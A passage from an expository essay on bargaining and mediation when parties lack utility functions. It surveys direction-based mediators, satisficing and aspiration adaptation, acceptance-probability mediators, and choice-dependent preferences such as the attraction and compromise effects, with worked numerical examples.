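The top row uses the strictest reading, which counts every objection Ben might have but only the answers he is sure of. If a deal gives Ann 60 units, she can demand 65 and threaten a 7 percent risk of breakdown. Ben has no sure answer, because under the square-root function he does better to give in than to hold out. Ben can also demand 5 more units and threaten a 10 percent risk. Under the straight-line function the demand is worth the risk to him, and Ann would rather give in. A deal must give Ann at least 66.7 units to survive her objections and no more than 50 to survive Ben's, so no deal survives both.

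The bottom row is the loosest reading, and it allows the same range as solving every completion of Ben's preferences. So the test doesn't help a mediator narrow down the deals.

The second row applies the definition word for word and gives a unique deal. But it treats Ben as if he were definitely the more cautious of the two, and gives him the smallest share that either function supports. That is hard to defend as a compromise with someone who hasn't made up his mind.

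The data sale is worse, because A can't compare a sale with no sale. A contest over who will risk breakdown only makes sense if both sides prefer a deal to breakdown. If A's loss is 30, A prefers breakdown to a sale at any price B is willing to pay, so A loses nothing by threatening it. No price is stable on the strict reading, while every price from 15 to 20 is stable on the loose reading, which is the same range as the Nash prices for A's possible losses.

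### Asking each party which way to move

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, avoid gambles altogether. Their method applies when deals vary continuously, as with a tax rate or the mix of stocks in a shared fund. A mediator needs two things from each party:

- its favourite deal
- the direction in which it would most like to move from any deal under discussion

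The mediator doesn't ask how much the party would gain by moving. If the party can't state a direction, the mediator can estimate one by proposing nearby deals and asking whether each is better, worse or equally good.

Starting from any deal x, the mediator repeatedly applies this rule:

new x = x + step size × sum over the parties of (distance from x to the party's favourite × the party's preferred direction)

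Each direction is an arrow of length 1, so a party pulls harder only if the current deal is further from its favourite. Without the distances, the method could be very unfair, because if two parties wanted to move in opposite directions along a line, their pulls would cancel everywhere and the talks would stop wherever they started. Gupta and colleagues note that two earlier direction-based methods have this problem.

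In their main example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. Party 1 has a cost of x², so it wants 0, and party 2 has a cost of (x − 1)², so it wants 1. Disagreement costs each of them 1. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' savings:

(1 − x²) × (1 − (x − 1)²)

This peaks at 0.5. Squaring party 1's cost gives x⁴, which ranks the deals in the same order, but the product is now

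(1 − x⁴) × (1 − (x − 1)²)

which peaks at about 0.596. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves further, to about 0.618.

Under the direction-based rule, party 1 pulls towards 0 with strength x and party 2 pulls towards 1 with strength 1 − x. The change at each step is the step size times (1 − 2x), which is zero only at 0.5. With a step size of 0.25, talks that begin at 0.2 move to 0.35, 0.425 and 0.4625. Squaring party 1's cost doesn't change that party's favourite outcome or the direction it pulls, so the result is still 0.5.

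The Nash solution's move from 0.5 to 0.596 may be reasonable if the costs describe attitudes to gambles. In that case, a party 1 with cost x² finds the midpoint as good as a 75 percent chance of its favourite deal and a 25 percent chance of disagreement. With cost x⁴, the chance of its favourite deal would have to be about 94 percent. Party 1 has become more cautious, so it does worse, as Ben did. But if the costs only represent a ranking, the move is arbitrary, and the direction-based rule is better because it avoids it.

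### What the direction-based method guarantees

The example also shows why no method based only on directions can always find the Nash solution. The two versions have the same directions but different Nash solutions. Gupta and colleagues prove this for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution too, and establish several properties of their own rule:

- The result doesn't change under any smooth, strictly increasing renumbering of a party's costs.
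- It doesn't depend on the order in which the mediator lists the parties.
- Wherever the process comes to rest, the deal is Pareto stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the parties' cost gradients is zero. If the costs are strictly convex, the deal is also Pareto efficient.
- If there is only one resting point, the rule satisfies contraction independence.

Their main theorem is that the process reaches its resting points from any start if the costs are strongly convex and smooth, meaning that each cost curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere and its slope never changes too abruptly. The steps must also shrink, but slowly enough that together they could still cover any distance.

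Strong convexity is an odd condition for a theory of rankings, because renumbering a ranking can destroy it. The cost function x² is strongly convex, but x⁴ gives the same ranking and isn't, because it is too flat near 0. Both produce the same sequence of deals, so the condition needs to hold for only one numbering of each party's ranking.

The proof appears to have a gap when a deal has more than one dimension. The proof shows that a key inequality holds for changes along a party's preferred direction and at right angles to it, then concludes that it holds for every change. But for a party that prefers lower values of x² + 100y², the inequality fails at the point (1, 0.01) for some changes between those two directions. The process may still converge, and the argument works when the deal is a single number, as in the example.

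### The assumption about distance

The rule avoids Shapley's impossibility result because it uses the distances between deals as well as the rankings. Gupta and colleagues argue that distance is a better basis than utility because all the parties share a space of deals. However, there is more than one way to measure distance in that space.

Suppose x is the side of a square plot of land and the parties describe the plot by its area instead. Their favourites are still 0 and 1, but the rule now chooses an area of 0.5, which means a side of about 0.707 instead of 0.5, even though the land and the parties' preferences haven't changed. If a deal covers pay and holidays, someone also has to decide how many dollars count as the same distance as a day off. The rule therefore requires choosing units for deals instead of comparing utilities, and choosing units is sometimes easier. Money and tax rates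 often have a natural scale, but the health ministry's treaties may not.

A party gains nothing by exaggerating its costs, but it can gain by lying about its favourite outcome. If party 2's true favourite is 0.8, reporting it truthfully leads to an outcome of 0.4, while claiming to want 1 leads to 0.5, which party 2 prefers.

The rule doesn't use the disagreement point either. If disagreement gave party 2 a loss of only 0.1, it would refuse any x below about 0.684, but the rule would still give 0.5. The mediator could exclude the unacceptable deals first. Party 1's favourite among the remaining deals would then be 0.684, and the rule would give about 0.842.

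### How the method performs

Gupta and colleagues tested the rule on ten agents with non-convex costs choosing positions on a plane. When they squared the size of the costs for half the agents, keeping the signs, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted heavily in favour of those agents, while the direction-based result remained balanced.

In another test, ten simulated investors chose a shared portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, and the mediator estimated their directions from comparisons. The estimates improved with more questions and got worse with more stocks. Even with few questions, the typical final portfolio was closer than the starting one to the portfolio reached with exact directions. But the mediator asked each investor up to 10,000 questions per step, for up to 1,000 steps, which is too many for a human investor to answer but feasible for software that represents one.

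The questions also assume complete preferences. An investor who can't compare two portfolios has no accurate answer, since "equally good" would wrongly record a tie. If the investor's preferences come from several utility functions, each may favour a different direction, but the mediator needs a single direction.

Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, apply the rule to training a neural network on several tasks, treating each task as a party and its error as the quantity to minimize. These error functions are rarely convex. For the nonconvex case, they prove that some subsequence of the steps converges to a Pareto stationary point, but the full sequence might not converge, and the point might not be efficient. The method matched leading alternatives on standard benchmarks and did much better when the tasks' errors were on very different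 scales.

Their simplest version takes a single step at a time and treats every task's favourite as equally far away, so each step depends only on the sum of the preferred directions. Murthy and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the longer version on a variety of problems. But it is the rule that Gupta and colleagues rejected as unfair, and on the line from 0 to 1 it would stop wherever it started.

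## Satisficing: accepting what is good enough

The direction-based mediator may require thousands of comparisons from each investor. Most people negotiate with much less effort. They decide roughly what they need and take the first offer that provides it. The economist Herbert Simon, who named this kind of choice "satisficing", gave the classic account of it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955).

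One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to answer each offer before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer that reaches this threshold, without asking whether a later one might be higher. The threshold, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who started too high will eventually find a buyer. A more persistent seller might widen the search before lowering the threshold.

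Simon argues that the seller never has offers of $25,000 and $16,000 at the same time. This is his main reply to the objection that the seller would prefer the higher price even if both were satisfactory. Looking for something good enough can also make an otherwise impossible problem manageable. In two chess positions that Simon examined, looking sixteen moves ahead meant considering about 10²⁴ possible lines of play. Searching only for clearly winning positions reduced this to fewer than 100.

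Thresholds also help a party that can't rank every outcome. Simon wrote that "the classical theory does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples," and proposed a separate threshold for each. Someone choosing a job could set a minimum salary and a minimum standard for the climate, and take the first job that meets both. The health ministry could require a certain number of lives saved and a certain amount of pain relief, without deciding how much pain relief is worth one life.

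Satisficing differs from Bewley's cautious rule, which compares an offer with the status quo. A ministry whose thresholds are below what it already has could accept a treaty that leaves it worse off.

### Why this isn't maximizing with search costs

A satisficer differs from a maximizer who considers whether further search is worthwhile. Simon showed that a maximizing seller's best threshold on any day is the price the seller can expect to get by waiting.

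Suppose the seller has three days, each day's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The thresholds follow by working backwards:

1. The last day's offer will be 50 on average.
2. On day two, the seller should therefore accept anything above 50.
3. On day one, waiting gives a 50 percent chance of a day-two offer above 50, which will average 75, and a 50 percent chance of going on to day three, which is worth 50. The average is 62.5, so the seller should accept anything above that.

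The maximizing seller also takes the first offer above a falling threshold, so it may be impossible to tell the two kinds of seller apart by watching them. But the maximizer needs to know how likely every offer is on every later day. Simon's satisficer doesn't know this, and instead starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations".

Nash's bargaining theory applies to a maximizing seller, who still ranks every price and every gamble over prices. For a pure satisficer, an offer is either satisfactory or not, which amounts to a utility of 1 or 0. If Ann needs 40 of the 100 units and Ben needs 30, Nash's product is 1 for every division that gives Ann between 40 and 70 units, so the formula can't choose among them.

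### Two demands that move

When the thresholds don't fit together, at least one of them has to move. A simple rule for this is:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher λ means slower adjustment. At 0.9, each round closes a tenth of the gap between what the party wanted and what it got.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units to share in every round. Each demands their current aspiration level, and both get nothing unless the demands fit. Ann opens at 70 and Ben at 60, and both have a λ of 0.9:

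| Failed rounds so far | Ann demands | Ben demands | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| 1 | 63 | 54 | 117 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 48.6 | 105.3 |
| 3 | 51.0 | 43.7 | 94.8 |

After three failures, the two demands fit within the total, and both people get what they asked for. Their aspirations now equal their payoffs, so the aspirations stop changing, even though about 5 units go unclaimed in every round. If a third person divided the spare units equally between them, their aspirations would rise towards 53.6 and 46.4, which together use all 100 units.

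The outcome depends on how quickly each of them adjusts:

| Ann's λ | Ben's λ | Failed rounds | Ann gets | Ben gets | Unclaimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 51.0 | 43.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 5 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 13 | 53.8 | 46.1 | less than 0.1 |

Ann gains about 12 units a round by adjusting more slowly than Ben. She also gets nothing for two extra rounds, so she comes out ahead only if they play at least 14 rounds. If Ben becomes equally slow, she loses most of the advantage and they both get nothing for 13 rounds.

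Neither person needs a utility function for this, or any knowledge of the other. But their opening demands and their stubbornness determine the division. When they adjust at the same speed, their shares stay in the ratio of those demands, 7 to 6, whether or not the demands were justified.

### How dissatisfaction can lead to cooperation

The same rule can help two parties cooperate. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) studies it in several two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If they play only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

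In the model, a player repeats an action that met its aspiration level. After a payoff below that level, it may switch, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. If both players aspire to about 2, mutual defection disappoints them both. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, which is even worse. Only mutual cooperation satisfies both, so they tend to keep switching until they reach it.

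If aspirations adjust quickly, however, a few rounds of mutual defection can bring them so close to 1 that neither player is likely to switch. The model therefore includes trembles, occasional random changes in a player's aspiration level. An upward tremble can make a player dissatisfied with mutual defection and restart the search. Karandikar and colleagues prove that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

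In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players have one obvious outcome to aim for. Bargaining is harder because several deals are efficient and the parties want different ones. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) applied the model to a game where one player proposes either 2 units each or 3 for herself and 1 for the other. The other player can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with nothing.

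Napel proves that the players almost never end up with nothing if adjustment is slow and trembles are rare. Either an equal or an unequal split can prevail, depending on how the trembles change aspirations. In Napel's baseline simulation, where λ was 0.8 and each player's aspiration trembled in 5 percent of rounds, the players split equally in about 62 percent of rounds and unequally in 37 percent.

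Slow adjustment gave players a larger average share here too, for much the same reason as it did for Ann. Being slow to change one's action after a big disappointment also helped, but when both players were this stubborn, they more often ended up with nothing. More surprisingly, frequent and large trembles were an advantage. An upward tremble leads a player to contest a bad split, and the opponent usually can't exploit a downward one because they don't notice it.

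### More than two parties

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, adapted the method to groups, and treat the lowering of aspirations as a form of bargaining. In their game, each agent has M units to divide between a private goal and a group goal. An agent's payoff is:

(average contribution − k × own contribution) / (M × (1 − k))

The number k measures how attractive it is for an agent to keep its units. When two agents have 10 units each and k is 0.6, each gets 1 if both contribute everything and 0 if both contribute nothing. If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor gets −0.25 and the other gets 1.25. An agent always does better for itself by contributing nothing. But if disagreement means that nobody contributes, the Nash solution is for everyone to contribute everything.

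A satisfied agent repeats its last contribution, and a dissatisfied one picks a new amount at random. Each agent sees only its own payoffs. If two agents start with aspirations of 1.5 and 2, no outcome satisfies both. Their aspirations then fall together, and full cooperation is usually the first outcome that satisfies both. In simulations, pairs of these agents usually reached full cooperation or close to it. Agents that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, usually ended up contributing nothing.

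Stimpson and Goodrich also prove that a satisficing agent can protect itself against partners who never contribute. As its aspiration falls, it goes through a period when only contributing nothing would satisfy it. The slower it adjusts, the longer this period lasts, and the more likely it is to try contributing nothing before it settles for something worse. With 10 units to allocate, their lower bound on the probability of success is only about 60 percent when λ is 0.99, but more than 99.9 percent with the slower adjustment of λ = 0.999. An agent that doesn't try contributing nothing in time may keep contributing to partners who give nothing back.

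Cooperation depends on several conditions:

- **Opening aspirations.** The guarantee of cooperation requires them to be high and similar. If they are low, a poor outcome may satisfy everyone first.
- **Speed.** Fast adjustment lets aspirations fall past the good outcomes before the agents find them. Slow adjustment is safer but can take a very long time.
- **Numbers.** With ten agents and a moderate number of choices, average payoffs fell towards 0.5, which is what the agents would get by contributing at random.

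Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, extended the guarantee to most games where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. If initial aspirations are suitable and adjust slowly enough, agents that all use the method will very probably reach a nearly efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome would improve every agent's payoff by more than a small amount. The 1 − λ in the rule may have to shrink exponentially as the number of agents grows, so the guarantee could be of little practical use to a large group.

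The method fails in some games. If an agent has an action that always gives it a fairly good result, it may settle on that action and never try anything else, even if another outcome would be better for everyone.

Crandall and Goodrich therefore added trembles that raise a satisfied agent's aspiration to slightly above the highest payoff it has seen. With trembles, agents don't need to start with high aspirations and can adapt when the game changes. In a two-agent version of the contribution game, the agents settled on full cooperation 86.6 percent of the time and on an inefficient outcome only 5 percent of the time. In a game with two efficient outcomes, each favouring a different agent, they settled on each outcome half the time.

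Without such trembles, low aspirations can last. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) study players who revise their aspirations only between rounds of many games each. They find that a stable pair of actions must be either Pareto efficient or a "protected" Nash equilibrium, roughly one where neither player can be hurt if the other deviates. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is protected, because a defector gains if the other player starts to cooperate. So two players who start with low aspirations may keep defecting.

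Changing partners may also make cooperation harder. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) studies a large population whose members share an aspiration level and meet new partners every period, and finds only partial cooperation.

### A mediator who doesn't know the thresholds

Ann and Ben went through several rounds without agreeing because neither knew what the other would accept. Bastianello and LiCalzi imagine a mediator who makes a single proposal instead. If either party refuses it, there is no deal. The mediator knows how each party ranks the deals but not its threshold for accepting one. She estimates how likely each party is to accept each deal, then proposes the one that both are most likely to accept.

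If she thinks the thresholds are independent, so that learning one would tell her nothing about the other, then:

chance that both accept = chance that Ann accepts × chance that Ben accepts

This has the same form as Nash's product but is much easier to interpret, because multiplying the probabilities of two independent events gives the chance that both happen.

Suppose the mediator thinks each threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. Ann's chance of accepting x units is then x/100, and Ben's chance of accepting the rest is (100 − x)/100. The product of these chances is highest at an even split, which has a 25 percent chance of success.

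Now suppose she thinks Ben is easier to satisfy, and that his chance of accepting is the square root of his fraction of the units. For example, she gives him a 50 percent chance of accepting 25 units. Her best proposal maximizes x × √(100 − x), the same expression as in the original 100-unit problem, so she offers Ann 66.7 units and Ben 33.3. The square root described Ben's caution about gambles in that problem, but here he gets less because the mediator expects him to settle for less.

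The thresholds may not be independent. If both parties face the same deadline, they may both become easier to satisfy as it approaches. But if house prices have been rising, a seller may hold out for more while a buyer becomes willing to accept a worse deal.

A dial that stops at a random point between 0 and 1 illustrates the effect on the formula. If Ann accepts when it stops below 0.7 and Ben when it stops below 0.6, the chance that both accept is 60 percent, the smaller of their two probabilities. This is the strongest possible positive connection between their thresholds. With the strongest negative connection, Ben accepts when the dial stops above 0.4. His chance of accepting is still 60 percent, but both now accept only when it stops between 0.4 and 0.7, which has a chance of 0.7 + 0.6 − 1, or 30 percent. If the thresholds were independent, the chance would be 42 percent.

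With the mediator's square-root view of Ben, the best proposals are:

| Thresholds | What the mediator maximizes | Ann's units | Chance that both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise and fall together | The smaller probability | 61.8 | 61.8% |
| Independent | The product | 66.7 | 38.5% |
| Move in opposite directions | The sum | 75 | 25% |

Bastianello and LiCalzi point out that these three rules correspond to well-known ideas of a fair deal. Maximizing the smaller probability is like the egalitarian solution, which equalizes the parties' gains, and maximizing the sum is like the utilitarian solution. In their framework, though, the choice among the three depends on a fact about the thresholds rather than a view about fairness.

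### What the mediator still has to know

The mediator doesn't need to know how either party feels about gambles, and the parties needn't have a settled view about them. The set of deals doesn't have to be convex, although without convexity several proposals may be equally likely to succeed. Bastianello and LiCalzi suggest choosing among them at random.

But each party must still have a complete and continuous ranking of the deals, and everyone must know these rankings. The mediator assumes that a party is more likely to accept a deal it ranks higher. She also assumes that a party would certainly refuse a deal it ranks equal to having no deal, and would certainly accept the best efficient deal it could hope for, given that the other party can veto.

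This approach avoids Shapley's impossibility result because it uses the mediator's estimate of what Ben will accept as well as the rankings. Renumbering Ben's utilities doesn't change that estimate. The cardinal information comes from the mediator's beliefs instead of Ben's preferences, so two mediators who know the same rankings can recommend different deals.

Bastianello and LiCalzi recover the original Nash solution by assuming that the parties maximize expected utility and that the mediator sets each party's chance of accepting a deal equal to its utility, on a scale from 0 for no deal to 1 for its best deal. Under certain conditions, their approach also covers the ordinal Nash solution. But it isn't obvious why a party's chance of accepting should equal its utility. Ben might find 25 units as good as a coin toss between everything and nothing, which gives them a utility of 0.5, yet refuse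 them every time because his threshold is 30.

The data sale doesn't meet their conditions, because A can't compare selling with not selling. Still, A can rank the prices, and a mediator can guess which ones it would accept. Suppose she thinks A's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30. B's highest acceptable price, she thinks, is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20, because B wants some profit. At a price p between 10 and 20, the chance that both accept is:

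(p − 10)/20 × (20 − p)/10

The best proposal is 15, which has a one-in-eight chance of success. This extension of the method selects a single price, but if A accepts, we learn only that 15 reached A's threshold. A may still be unable to say whether selling the data was better than keeping it.

### When it is enough that everyone is satisfied

Mutual satisfaction is a sensible standard when there are good reasons for the thresholds. If Ann needs 40 units to run her business and Ben needs 30 to run his, a deal that gives both enough achieves something important, and looking for the perfect division of the remaining 30 may not be worth the trouble. Similarly, if the health ministry's thresholds are the least that its patients need, those thresholds may be a better guide than an exchange rate the ministry had to invent.

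The standard is much weaker when the thresholds only reflect what people are used to. Suppose Ben has always received little and opens by demanding 20 units, while Ann demands 70. Their demands are compatible immediately, so both are satisfied, but 10 units are wasted in every round. Under the aspiration rule, Ben will never ask for more, because he always gets what he expects. A mediator who wanted only an agreement would have no reason to raise his share either. An observer can't tell from Ben's satisfaction whether he needs only 20 units or has learned not to hope for more. The problem is also familiar outside bargaining theory. *Aspirations, Poverty and Economic Change* (Ray, 2002) describes a close connection between poverty and a failure of aspirations.

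High thresholds deserve the same suspicion. Ann's 70 may be no better justified than Ben's 20, and a party that expects to face a mediator has a reason to seem hard to please. In Bastianello and LiCalzi's model, Ben would have received 50 units instead of 33.3 if the mediator had thought his chance of accepting was equal to his fraction of the units, and 66.7 if she had thought it was the square of that fraction.

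A mediator can test a threshold by checking whether it changes when the person has better information. The mediator could tell Ben that 100 units are available, that 10 of them are going to waste and that people in his position usually get 45. If he still wants only 20, his satisfaction is better evidence that the deal is good for him. If he raises his demand, the earlier agreement depended on his not knowing what was possible. This test does deliberately what an upward tremble does by chance. In both cases, Ann and Ben may go through some empty rounds before their demands fit again.

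## Parties whose choices depend on the options shown

In Delecroix's protocol, adding a price to the list could change the agreement even though both parties ranked the other prices as before. A party's own choice between two deals can also depend on which other deals are offered.

Suppose Ann runs a firm and wants to hire Ben. She has three packages in mind:

- The pay package offers $60,000 and 15 days of holiday.
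- The holiday package offers $52,000 and 30 days of holiday.
- The winter package is the same as the holiday package, except that Ben must take all his days off in winter, the firm's busiest season.

Ann likes the holiday package best, because the lower salary saves her more than the extra days cost. She ranks the pay package second and the winter package last. Ben's choice depends on which packages he sees:

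| Packages on offer | Ben chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Pay, holiday | Pay |
| Pay, winter | Pay |
| Holiday, winter | Holiday |
| Pay, holiday, winter | Holiday |

This table is a choice function, which records what a party picks from each set of options without assuming that the party ranks them. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives independence of irrelevant alternatives as the condition under which a ranking fits the record. This condition, which is Nash's contraction independence applied to one party's choices, requires that removing options the party didn't choose doesn't change its choice.

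Ben violates the condition because he chooses the holiday package when offered all three packages but the pay package when offered only the first two. No utility function fits both choices, because it would have to give the holiday package a higher number than the pay package to fit the first choice and a lower number to fit the second. Without a utility function for Ben, Nash's formula cannot be applied.

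Such a switch isn't always a mistake. If Ben learned from the winter package that most of the staff can't choose their dates, he might reasonably start to value a free choice of dates more. But suppose he already knew that, and only the options shown changed.

### The attraction and compromise effects

Ben's switch is an example of the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it. The marketing researcher Joel Huber and two colleagues identified the effect in 1982. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant Cross pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46 percent.

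The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes. When Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between cameras priced at about $170 and $240, half chose each. When the choice also included a $470 camera, 57 percent chose the $240 one, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive.

Different people saw the short and long menus, so the results don't show any one person switching. But if everyone had a stable ranking, a new option could only draw people away from the old ones, so the share choosing the Cross pen or the middle camera could not rise unless the two groups differed to begin with. Some theorists explain both effects as a bargain between the chooser's own criteria, such as price and quality.

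A sensible shortcut can also make choices depend on the options shown. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first eliminates any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose hotel B has more stars and a lower price than hotel C, and the complicated rule favours A over B and C over A. The traveller picks C when the options are A and C. If B is added, the traveller eliminates C and picks A.

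### How an unwanted option can shift a deal

If Ann offers only the pay and holiday packages, Ben takes the pay package. If she adds the winter package, he switches to the holiday package and accepts $8,000 less. She hasn't lied to him or threatened him, and she would be sorry if he took the winter package.

Ann could instead try the compromise effect by adding a package with $44,000 and 45 days off, which would put the holiday package in the middle. This is riskier for her, since Ben might like the new package. A decoy works best when she can be sure that nobody wants it.

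The order of the questions matters too. If Ann first asks whether Ben wants the winter package, and he says no, he then chooses between the other two and takes the pay package. Rubinstein and Salant point out that a party that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives may choose differently when it sees three options at once than when it makes the same choice in two stages.

So Ben can protect himself by setting aside what he certainly doesn't want and then looking again at what remains. The traveller has a harder problem, because his choices run in a circle, with hotel A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. If he compares two hotels and then compares the winner with the third, whoever chooses the first pair can send him to any of the three.

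These examples make consent harder to interpret. Ben freely accepted the holiday package, but he would have accepted the pay package just as freely if he had been shown fewer options. To judge whether the deal benefits him, a mediator needs a standard that doesn't assume he has a stable ranking.

### Counting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to trust a person's choices wherever those choices are consistent. By their criterion, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of what other options are available or how the options are presented, including their order and which one is the default.

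For Ben, the criterion ranks both the pay package and the holiday package above the winter package, because he never chooses the winter package when either is available. It does not rank the pay and holiday packages against each other, because he has chosen each when the other was available.

The ranking can have gaps, but it can't run in a circle. If a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, the person couldn't choose any of them when all three were available, because a would rule out b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a. But the person has to choose something. The ranking need not be transitive. Someone offered two options at a time might choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, but take a when all three are available. Then a is better than b and b is better than c, but a and c are unranked.

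Bernheim and Rangel call a deal efficient if no other available deal is better for everyone in this sense. If Ben always took the holiday package over the pay package, the pay package would be inefficient, because Ann prefers the holiday package too. Since Ben sometimes takes the pay package instead, both packages are efficient.

The set of efficient deals can grow much more than this. Suppose Ann and Ben negotiate over Ben's holiday one day at a time, and each day off costs Ann $500. A day off is worth between $300 and $700 to Ben, depending on which number someone happened to mention before the talks.

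- If a day were always worth $300 to him, both would gain by swapping a day off for $400 in pay. Only deals with as little holiday as possible would be efficient.
- If a day were always worth $700, both would gain by adding a day for $600 less pay. Only deals with as much holiday as possible would be efficient.
- With the whole range, Ben clearly gains from giving up a day only for more than $700, and Ann will pay at most $500. He clearly gains from buying one only for less than $300, and Ann wants at least $500. Every number of days is efficient.

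Ben's range has the same effect as the dataset owner's, but it comes from the influence of an irrelevant number. Bernheim and Rangel show the same widening for two people trading two goods, where the standard theory's line of efficient divisions becomes a band.

People's choices may conflict so often that the criterion ranks almost nothing and nearly every deal is efficient. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the ranking may be "extremely coarse" when conflicts are severe, but they prove that it approaches the standard ranking as the conflicts become small. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim adds that people's choices are generally quite coherent under useful theories of behaviour, so the criterion can still rank many options.

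Bernheim and Rangel's other reply is to exclude choices made by someone who misperceived the options, because of a lapse of attention or memory or a wrong forecast of the consequences. They would use findings from psychology and neuroscience to identify such cases. With those choices excluded, the criterion can rank more pairs of options.

This is reasonable where there is a clear error, but it may not help Ben. He understands all three packages in both situations, so it isn't obvious which choice to discard. Asking him which one he stands by doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, his answer is another choice, and someone would have to decide that it outranks the rest.

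Rubinstein and Salant object, more basically, that choices may not show what is good for a person at all. Someone who seems to choose the better of two job candidates may just be taking the file on top of the pile. They also doubt that choices alone can support the idea of a Pareto improvement. Suppose two people would both rather meet at one café than at another, but each can choose only their own destination. Neither ever chooses between "both at the first café" and "both at the second", so no choice in that situation reveals the preference that makes one meeting better for both.

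Bernheim defends his approach by arguing that the alternatives, measuring well-being directly or inferring it from behaviour, have serious conceptual problems of their own. That may justify using choices as evidence, but it doesn't address the point about the cafés. That point applies to most agreements, because a deal usually needs both parties to act.

### Judging the opportunities instead of the outcome

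In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden assesses economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, rather than by ranking outcomes for people like Ben. He holds that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. Richard Godden, in a review of Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, quotes the central idea that, from each citizen's own point of view, "more opportunity for that person is better than less".

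In a negotiation, mutual benefit would then depend on which transactions are open to the parties. If Ann and Ben could both agree to the pay package but a rule prevented them from signing it, the rule would take an opportunity away from them. This is true even if nobody knows whether Ben really prefers more pay or more holiday.

Sugden tests the criterion on a model economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers whose choices don't fit any ranking. The economy satisfies the criterion in equilibrium. In a related theorem, Bernheim and Rangel show that competitive markets produce efficient results under almost any pattern of consumer choice, as long as firms maximize profits and every choice counts as evidence.

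The objection is that Sugden's criterion permits exploitation through framing. Ann's longer menu gives Ben every option he had before and one more. If more opportunity is always better, he has no grounds to complain about the winter package, even though Ann added it only to get him to accept less money.

Sugden defends the criterion by arguing that it treats people as responsible agents. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he also argues that the failures of the standard theory of choice are systemic and not merely the result of errors. On this view, Ben's two choices may not reflect any coherent preference that Ann's menu could distort.

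This is a good reply to a mediator who claims to know what Ben truly wants, but a less convincing defence of Ann. Even if Ben is responsible for his choice, Ann is responsible for the menu, which she designed to influence him. A rival employer might limit the damage by offering Ben better terms, but many negotiations have only one possible counterparty.

*Taking psychology seriously* makes a related criticism based on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of what people need to act autonomously. It argues that Sugden's proposal is a step in the right direction but doesn't take enough from psychology. A criterion that counted how well someone can use an opportunity might distinguish a helpful addition to a menu from a decoy, but it would also need the kind of judgement about other people's choices that Sugden wants to avoid.

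### Designing the menu for a collective goal

If menus influence choices, a mediator can design the menus. In *Behavioral Implementation*, de Clippel (2012) asks which collective goals a designer can achieve when participants have choice functions instead of rankings. A goal specifies the right outcome for each possible pattern of choice. The participants know how everyone chooses, but the designer knows only which patterns are possible.

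She uses a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the participants' messages into an outcome. With everyone else's messages fixed, each participant can reach certain outcomes by changing their own message. The messages are in equilibrium if each participant would choose the actual outcome from those they can reach. If everyone has a stable ranking, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

A mechanism secures the goal if, for every possible pattern of choices, its equilibria lead to the right outcomes and no others. De Clippel proves that this is possible only if the goal passes a test that later work calls consistency. For each pattern and each right outcome x, there must be a set of options for each participant such that:

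1. Every participant chooses x from their own set.
2. If the pattern changes but every participant still chooses x from the same sets, x is still a right outcome.

In an equilibrium that leads to x, each participant chooses x from the set of outcomes they could reach by changing their own message. If everyone would still choose x from those sets under another pattern of choices, the same messages are an equilibrium there too, and the mechanism produces x again. So if the mechanism works, x must also be a correct outcome under that pattern.

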